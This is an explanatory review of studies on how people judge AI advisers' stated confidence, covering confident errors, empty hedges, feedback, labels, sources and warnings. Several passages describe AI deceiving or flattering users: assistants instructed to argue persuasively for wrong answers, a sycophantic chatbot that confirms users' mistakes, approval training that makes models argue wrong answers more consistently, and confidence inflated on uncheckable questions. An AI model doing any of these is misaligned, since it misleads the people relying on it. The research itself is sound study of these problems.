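1. Perceived accuracy starts at 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116 in log odds, or 89%.
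2. The error is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
5. The next time the AI states 90%, perceived accuracy is 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179 in log odds, or about 76%.

The same mistake also raises perceived accuracy at 10% confidence from 29% to 43%, because the person now gives less weight to stated confidence. After three such mistakes in a row, sensitivity would be negative, and the person would trust an answer given at 10% confidence more than one given at 90%.

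The rate of 0.18 is only illustrative. The researchers centred their assumptions on it before fitting the model, and the rates they then estimated varied widely. Among people with the reversed AI, the rate for sensitivity after a wrong answer was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. In the worked example, a single mistake would lower sensitivity from 0.69 to −0.29 at the learners' rate, but only to 0.66 at the non-learners' rate.

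Even so, "non-learners" is a little unfair. Their average sensitivity began above zero and finished at 0.01, so on average they no longer treated high confidence as a good sign. They hadn't worked out that it was a bad one. (The average could also hide some people who still followed the figures and others who had partly reversed them.)

With the overconfident AI, people mostly changed their cut-off, the stated confidence above which they believed an answer. A person with the average starting values would believe any answer given at more than about 30% confidence. With the average final values, the cut-off was about 66%, still below the best one of about 75%.

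The model correctly predicts 75% of people's judgements, which is respectable for a model with two components, but people who simply tried different cut-offs might have behaved similarly. The researchers also conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors, though the study's design may partly explain this result. For instance, they estimate that wrong answers from the overconfident AI hardly changed people's sensitivity. Most of those answers came at around 50% confidence, where the log odds are near zero and the learning rule would leave sensitivity almost unchanged at any learning rate.

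### Smaller distortions

People are worse at correcting for misleading confidence when they have to compare two sources and the correction is modest. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Anna is now 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% sure. Someone who adjusts for how far off their earlier expectations were should ask Emma, because her real chance of solving it is nearer 80%, while Anna's is about 60%.

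Sixty people watched two fictional advisers guess which of two pictures showed a particular alien. They saw the right answer after each of 120 trials, and every 30 trials they saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets on cases where the advisers disagreed, without seeing the pictures. In the main test, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. A bettor who had corrected for overconfidence would have followed the overconfident adviser only when that adviser's stated confidence was more than about 15 points higher than the other's.

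People's choices didn't fit this prediction. Calibration still mattered, though, since more confident advisers had more influence only if they were also calibrated. People seem to have noticed that some advisers' confidence was misleading without learning how much to discount it.

They did worse than the people who judged the dots, possibly because the distortion was smaller or because they mostly watched instead of committing to a judgement before each answer.

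### An assistant that is always right or always wrong

If a chatbot sounds equally firm about everything, users have no variation in confidence to learn from, so they can work out only how far to trust it overall (baseline trust, in the terms of the model). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in four experiments that varied how reliable an assistant was but not how confident it said it was.

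Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and asked it to be as persuasive as possible. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for the right answer half the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded them.

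| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: one the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: one the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: the one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third: the one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The third experiment is the most useful because it randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments ran at different times. The table leaves out half of these participants, who had no conversations and saw only a message stating the "correct answer". Those messages persuaded far fewer people than the conversations did, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, helpful messages persuaded 25% of people and unhelpful ones 6%, compared with 19% and 16% without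 feedback.

The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant. With 97 people across the two groups, the experiment could have missed a real advantage for the helpful assistant of up to about 10 points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one anywhere near the 46 points seen with feedback.

Learning also made some people's answers worse. On the last question of this experiment, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded gave up a right one. Feedback seems to have made people less likely to be persuaded by the assistant that had been unhelpful (21%, compared with 48% without feedback) but more likely to be persuaded by the one that had been helpful (67%, compared with 38%). The average across the two assistants was almost the same with feedback as without it.

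AI systems may gain more from a good record than people do. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, AI advisers succeeded on the last question 90% of the time after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. The human advisers often gave poor explanations even when they had the right answer, so the people they advised may have had less reason to credit them for it.

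### Suspicion without resistance

After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked people how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely that it "was intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer". The question about instructions comes close to asking whether someone had managed what the adviser said.

In the third experiment, people who had no feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as more deceptive and less persuasive than the helpful one, yet it had persuaded them at least as often. So people can suspect that a system is misleading them and still be persuaded by it.

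That reading needs some caution. People gave their ratings after the last conversation, and the question may have made them suspicious, so they may not have been suspicious when they chose their answers. The consent form had also warned that the study involved some deception. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, the deception ratings didn't differ significantly. The averages don't show whether the most suspicious people were also the hardest to persuade.

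Even with feedback, people relied on an assistant they distrusted. In the first experiment, they rated their willingness to follow the unhelpful assistant in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but it had just persuaded 61% of them. They were unsure about the last question and had no argument of their own, while the assistant offered one.

Feedback didn't tell people why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, people with the unhelpful assistant rated their agreement that it was in error at 5.7 out of 7, and that it had been deliberately instructed to mislead at 5.9. For the helpful assistant, the ratings were 4.3 and 4.2. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. But agreeing with both explanations was reasonable, since an assistant instructed to mislead also says incorrect things, and four wrong answers reveal little about their cause.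 One way to investigate the cause would have been to ask the assistant the same question without first taking a side, but the experiment didn't allow this.

### Learning without being told the answer

People who get no feedback can still compare advice with what they think they know. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser has about a 20% chance of being right. If the person was only guessing, they learn almost nothing from the disagreement. Over many answers, a person who gives more weight to the cases they are sure about can work out which advisers are reliable.

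Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots. After each judgement, one of four virtual advisers with a human face and voice gave an opinion, and the person could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Each adviser appeared 100 times. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. All four said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. At each level of accuracy, one adviser was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other's choice of phrase was unrelated to whether it was right.

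People trusted advisers more, and were more influenced by them, when the advisers were more accurate or better calibrated. Hearing the tone made no significant difference, although with 23 people in each group only a large difference would have shown up.

Very different conditions may explain why this seems to contradict what Jones and colleagues found without feedback. Participants had 100 encounters with each adviser instead of four conversations. Their own judgement was also a useful guide, since they were right about 71% of the time. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed that guide in the first four conversations by choosing two questions people had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly. Even across the full set of 30 questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Most people's confidence is probably more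 informative on everyday subjects, so the experiments may understate what users could learn on their own.

People without feedback caught some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one. But those who had resisted the unhelpful assistant's false claims were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough of their answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

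Agreement is also a misleading guide when an adviser shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with people separately from how often they were right. People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how much the advice influenced people. Even people who had feedback preferred the advisers who agreed with them. People who learn this way would come to trust a sycophantic chatbot, because it would look more reliable each time it confirmed one of their mistakes.

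### When ordinary users get feedback

Users can check some answers quickly and clearly. A program runs or crashes, and a shop that a chatbot said was open turns out to be shut. Jones and colleagues point out that much ordinary use involves answers that are harder to check. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear. A failed job application could have many causes besides the chatbot's advice. Questions about history, politics or personal relationships may never have a decisive answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to spot mistakes.

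Feedback doesn't always change people's stated beliefs, either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. After every trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

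How much a person should revise their belief about an AI's accuracy after seeing a new answer depends on how firmly they held that belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall to 7/11, or 64%. Someone who updated half as much as they should would say 67%, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by three points.

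That may be part of the explanation. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. When people did change their estimate, on average they changed it by about as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. An unchanged report could mean that the person learned nothing, or that they rounded away a small change. But people who reported the same estimate in all 30 trials ended about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, so at least some of them probably hadn't learned from the feedback.

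People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, they started the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. This is sensible if performance on one task predicts performance on another, but Liu, Zong and colleagues found that the accuracy behind a phrase like "fairly certain" varies from one set of questions to another. A correction that someone learned by checking a chatbot's code could therefore be wrong for its medical answers, and they may never get the feedback they need to fix it.

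### Learning to ignore empty hedges

Users do best to ignore a hedge that is unrelated to accuracy. In the learning model, this means a sensitivity of zero, which is roughly where the non-learners with the reversed AI ended up. But those people repeatedly saw a strong signal that contradicted their expectations. An empty hedge contradicts a user's expectations only occasionally, because some hedged answers are wrong and some unhedged ones are right, as the user would expect.

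Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time when it doesn't hedge and 60% of the time when it does, but it is actually right 75% of the time either way. The user would have to check about 30 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of discovering this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the chatbot hedges one answer in ten, it would take about 300 answers to get 30 hedged ones. If the user expects a gap of only 15 points, they would have to check about 130 of each kind.

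The uncalibrated advisers, whose "I'm sure" meant nothing, are the closest any of these experiments comes to a direct test. Across both groups, saying "I'm sure" instead of "I think" increased an uncalibrated adviser's influence less than it increased a calibrated adviser's, but the adjustment was small. The adviser's words accounted for about 12% of the variation in influence, and the difference between calibrated and uncalibrated advisers in how much those words mattered accounted for about 0.4%. After 100 encounters with each adviser, people still took the words largely at face value. In the group without feedback, the adjustment wasn't statistically significant.

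A user who learned to ignore empty hedges would still not know which answers were wrong, because the hedges don't contain that information. The overconfident dot-counting AI's confidence figures did contain it, so people could recover it. By ignoring the hedges, the user would also lose the reminder to check that helped people in the random-hedge experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Users also have to relearn any correction when the relationship between confidence and accuracy changes, which may happen whenever a developer updates a model or its style. Unintended overconfidence will probably stay much the same until someone retrains the model, so users who get feedback can learn to correct for it. But someone who manages a system's confidence for their own ends can keep it accurate on questions users can check and inflate it on the rest. Users who learned from the answers they checked would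 then trust the system most on the questions where its confidence was inflated.

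## What a confident wrong answer does to trust and to the user's own certainty

The effect of a confident wrong answer depends on whether the user finds out. In a betting game, people who saw an AI make five confident errors were still betting less 25 questions later. In experiments where nobody corrected the AI, people who could consult it answered questions they would otherwise have left blank. They got far fewer right, yet felt more than twice as sure of their answers.

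### Five confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, such as a painting found in a hidden vault, so people couldn't know the answers or look them up. For each question, people said whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and immediately learned the result. They won the amount they bet if their judgement was correct and lost it otherwise.

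The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only answers of this kind. After the tenth question, a second group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with confidence of at least 70%. The second group bet less on average (5 cents, compared with 7 in the first group) and judged the AI correctly less often (78% of the time, compared with 89%).

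A third group saw five right answers with confidence of 40% or less. Their bets fell much less than those of people who had seen the confident errors, but they later won almost as little per question, 4.2 cents compared with 4.0. The group that saw neither won 5.2 cents.

No group saw five low-confidence errors in a row, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI's confidence from the effect of five consecutive errors. But the first group saw about 18 low-confidence errors over the whole game, and their bets rose as they learned to read the percentages.

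Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
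| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After five errors, people's judgement recovered almost completely, as might be expected with immediate feedback, but their bets didn't. Someone who is right 90% of the time would win the most on average by betting the full 10 cents every time, so the small bets cost them money. A low bet means that a person doubts their own reading of the AI, not necessarily that they distrust the AI, because they could also bet that it was wrong.

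Some of this caution was reasonable. In the first ten questions, people would typically have seen two or three right answers with confidence of 70% or more, and no wrong ones. They then saw five wrong ones. It would have taken about nine more questions for them to have seen as many right answers as wrong ones at that level, and nobody told them that the errors wouldn't come back.

The caution also spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who notices a chatbot's confident error about history may therefore also doubt its arithmetic.

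### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

Research on courtroom witnesses provides the missing comparison by keeping the error the same and changing only how sure the witness sounded. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007).

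In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness was also wrong about when the thief left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness was uncertain and had made the mistake as when the witness was confident and hadn't.

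In the second experiment, 103 participants at first favoured a confident witness to a car accident over an uncertain one who contradicted the story. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the same participants found the uncertain witness more credible. The first experiment had only about 12 readers per version, but the two results agree.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this pattern by suggesting that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they see evidence of how the two are related. In their account, credibility then depends on whether the source was justified in believing what it said. Jurors can often judge this, for example by asking whether a witness had a clear view. A user who catches a chatbot in a confident error has much less evidence for judging this, and may lose trust in it without knowing what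 produced the confidence.

### Confidence when checking has a price

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this depends on feedback. People estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice from a fictional adviser and could then revise their estimates. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row.

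In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those photographs and rated the advisers' credibility out of 5. Among advisers who were always wrong, the confident one scored 2.23 and the unsure one 2.84. Among those who were always right, the confident one scored slightly higher, at 4.00 against 3.67.

In the second study, 377 people either got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, got no feedback, or could buy it. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means they adopted the adviser's estimate completely.

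| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, people moved much further towards advisers who had been right, and the difference between confident and unsure advisers could easily have been chance. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect and accuracy had none.

The people who could buy feedback are the most like chatbot users, who can often check an answer with some effort. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and an accurate estimate could earn up to two. People bought it for 32% of the photographs when the adviser was unsure but only 13% when the adviser was confident, so a confident adviser's errors were less likely to be discovered. Those who never bought feedback moved their estimates 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 42% towards an unsure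 one's. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence because people chose whether to buy.

### What users say after meeting false answers

Outside the laboratory, discovering errors doesn't always seem to reduce trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users said they had encountered hallucinations, false answers that sound plausible. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% that it had fallen a little and 31% that it had fallen a lot.

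Unchanged trust can mean several things. Some people were sceptical from the start, while others trusted ChatGPT with everyday questions but not with important ones. Some may not have noticed any errors, and one participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The figures for lost trust are also hard to interpret, because at least two people seem to have lost theirs during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop.

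People probably overstate how often they check AI answers. In the survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, but some of them also admitted they relied on its summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which only 27% of users in Germany said they regularly checked what AI produced.

### Wrong answers that nobody corrected

An error that people don't discover can't reduce their trust, but it can still affect their judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

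The AI's answers were specific and unhedged. When asked what the character Monica drives in an Italian comedy, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 in one answer and an Alfa Romeo in another, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. The researchers had instructed the model to answer briefly, which may have encouraged the lack of hedging.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured accuracy, and some of their participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

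| Experiment | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups without payment, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. They must have given up right answers or never tried to work them out. Copying every stored answer used after the first experiment would have scored about 6% to 11%, close to the actual 9.2%. Of those 18 answers, one was acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme (a green turtle) and another was partly acceptable (a white football kit with the wrong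 trim).

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Without the AI or payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100, close to the 27.6% they got right. With the AI, it averaged 75.9, though they got only 10% right. If people used the scale as a percentage, access to the AI took them from nearly calibrated to overconfident by about 66 points.

Payment made people consult the AI a little less (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment), and they got more answers right, but they still rarely declined to answer. Under the payment rule, the average person in that experiment would have lost about 38 cents with the AI and 7 cents without it. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and people declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to request it.

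Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest questions correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good advice and felt about 76% sure. If so, the main fault was that the AI didn't signal that its answers might be wrong. The improvement with payment still suggests that people had some useful knowledge or doubts that they otherwise ignored. In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro described their behaviour as "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion.

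The experiments don't show how much of the effect came from the AI's confident tone, since none of them included a version that hedged. They also don't show whether an AI that was usually right would reduce people's "I don't know" answers by as much.

People reject some bad advice from an AI that is sometimes right. Futurism reports that in an experiment on "cognitive surrender", 359 people followed ChatGPT's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. If each decision to follow or reject an answer is treated as a judgement of whether it was right, the AUC is about 0.56, similar to that of people who judged chatbots' written explanations.

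### How an AI's confidence becomes the user's own

Even helpful advice can leave people too sure of their answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had 1,161 people each answer ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants could then revise both the answer and the estimate. One group revised without new information, another after seeing an AI's answer, and a third after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The AI answers came from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

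| What people saw | Right answers, before → after | Own confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| AI's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| AI's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

People who saw the AI's confidence became 16 points surer but only 7.5 points more accurate. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the percentage didn't significantly improve accuracy, but it made people significantly more overconfident. Li and colleagues had found that people's confidence tends to move towards an AI's, but here the rise can also be compared with the gain in accuracy that would have justified it.

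The AI's percentages were too high, but they still contained useful information. When the AI stated more than 90%, seeing its answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by about 12 points and their overconfidence by about 4. When it stated a lower percentage, accuracy didn't improve, and overconfidence rose by 16 points. Sun and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o imply that when it stated 85% confidence, it was right only about 41% of the time. People should have taken 85% as a warning, but it was well above their own average of about 68%, so it probably looked reassuring.

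People who had been less sure of their first answer were affected most. Their accuracy improved by 12 points and their overconfidence grew by 14, while surer people hardly changed. This matters when people decide how much to stake on an answer. Sun and colleagues show mathematically that someone who invests more as they grow more confident can end up worse off after seeing the AI's advice, even if the advice makes them more accurate.

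A similar gap appears when people judge their overall performance. WBUR (2026) describes a study in which people used AI on 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored three points higher on average than people without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points.

### Why trust questionnaires can miss the problem

A trust questionnaire can reflect only the errors people know about. In the weight-guessing experiment without feedback, people rated the credibility of advisers who had been wrong every time at 3.40 out of 5, and of advisers who had been right every time at 3.34. With free feedback, the rating for the wrong advisers fell to 2.69, so people were not indifferent to accuracy.

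Confidence makes this worse by discouraging people from checking. Suppose two chatbots each give 20 wrong answers, one confidently and the other with hedges, and users check their answers as often as people bought feedback on confident and unsure advisers. Users would discover two or three of the confident errors and six of the hedged ones. Each confident error would probably damage trust more if discovered, but most would go unnoticed. The chatbot that hedged could therefore get the lower trust rating even if its errors misled fewer people.

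Users' own certainty can also hide errors. Someone who has accepted a wrong answer and feels 76% sure of it has little reason to check it, and may count the exchange as a success when rating the chatbot.

Low trust ratings can also mislead, because people may still follow an adviser they rate poorly. In Sah and colleagues' first study, feedback made people rate a confident adviser who was wrong as less credible than an unsure one who was wrong, but they didn't follow the confident adviser significantly less. When feedback was for sale, people who didn't buy it rated their advisers lower than buyers did, but they still moved most of the way toward what the confident advisers said.

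## Whether warnings, confidence labels and sources help users judge answers

Users discover few of a chatbot's errors on their own, so developers have added confidence labels, links to sources and warnings that AI can make mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested labels and sources in an experiment with 5,151 Americans, and also included eight interviews and a survey of 1,000 people. A "high confidence" label slightly raised people's estimates of an answer's accuracy, by about as much as the answer being right did. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

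### One label on one answer

Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. The answer came with one of these additions, or with nothing:

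- a label of high or low confidence, in small text or in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources and a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a suggestion to double-check

People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong answers at 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62.

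The researchers assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so following them couldn't have helped anyone. As a rough estimate, assuming the ratings follow bell curves, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.55. The AUC would have been about 0.59 if every right answer had carried a high label and every wrong one a low label, and 0.50 if those labels had been reversed. People gave the labels little weight, perhaps because they had only a screenshot to look at and nothing to decide, so even perfect labels would have helped only slightly.

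The style of display made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest with the text label and lowest with the percentage, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations, and the differences between displays disappeared. A label adds nothing once the user knows whether the answer is right, so this result doesn't show that labels are useless. Participants saw only one answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether a misleading label would make them doubt the next one.

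Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation the label created. But high-confidence labels had also raised trust beforehand, so trust could have fallen further and still ended up at the same level.

### What people think the label measures

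The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

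Someone who takes a stated confidence of 85% as a probability expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who takes it as proof that the answer was checked may see no reason to look further. The second person would misread the figure even if it were perfectly calibrated.

All of these interpretations also assume that the company reports the percentage honestly. If a company had raised it to make its chatbot more persuasive, a user who thought it measured agreement with a source would be looking for the wrong kind of error.

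In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked elsewhere online or read the chatbot's sources.

### Sources and explanations

A link gives users a way to check whether an answer is right, which a percentage doesn't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links.

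Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links made people follow wrong answers less often and right answers more often, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations that contradicted themselves did help, because people followed wrong answers less often than when the explanation was consistent or missing. But users can't count on these contradictions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made models argue more consistently for wrong answers, which would remove this clue.

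Explanations and links each made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Either could therefore make it harder for people to discover that an answer they had accepted was wrong.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people used an AI system to check factual claims. Everyone could open the documents behind its verdicts, and some also saw explanations of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information. The information people find useful doesn't always make them more accurate, but this preference fits the results for links.

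### How often people check

Links help most when people open them. In a UK survey commissioned in 2026 by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, 26% of users clicked on a chatbot's links to verify its answers, compared with 34% in Google's AI search mode and 41% in search without AI, according to The Brussels Times.

Many people seem to judge a chatbot's answer by the name of its source. When they considered the source trustworthy, 90% believed the chatbot, compared with 25% when they considered it neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy and 10% when they considered it untrustworthy. About a third did no further checking if they trusted the source highly. A good source is a sensible reason to believe a claim, but only if the chatbot has reported it correctly. If a chatbot misreports a respected newspaper, people may believe the mistake because they trust the newspaper.

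The sponsor has an interest in these results because its members earn money when readers visit their sites. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) calls the members' current relationship with AI platforms unsustainable and says technology companies must act. Findings that few people click, and that publishers' names make AI answers believable, support that case. However, the research company Ipsos ran the survey with a nationally representative sample, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026).

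Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true.

### A button for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a special tool would make people check an AI's answers. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave each of them false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people had a more conversational assistant than others. Each person also got one of four set-ups: no way to check, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to click before going on.

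People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers think this is because a chatty style makes people forget their usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Developers can easily change this style, which has nothing to do with whether an answer is right.

The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and that nearly half of those given the option clicked it. Those who clicked may already have been more suspicious, so the check may not explain all of the difference in trust.

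A bigger limit for designers is that the assistant's information was always false, so any feature that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The Theta experiment is a better test because it included correct answers, which people could have wrongly rejected.

### Warnings that never change

Most chatbots display a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In the publishers' survey, 37% of people, and almost half of those aged 45 to 54, did not realise that AI makes errors. By contrast, 81% of the Americans surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month, even if only rarely. They all used AI at least monthly, which may explain much of the difference.

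Reading a warning doesn't seem to change much either. *Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on texts that people believed an AI had written, alone or with a human. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, details the first, from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Participants read an introduction to automated writing that was neutral, stressed its strengths or stressed its weaknesses, and then read two short articles about climate change, one neutral and one emotional in tone.

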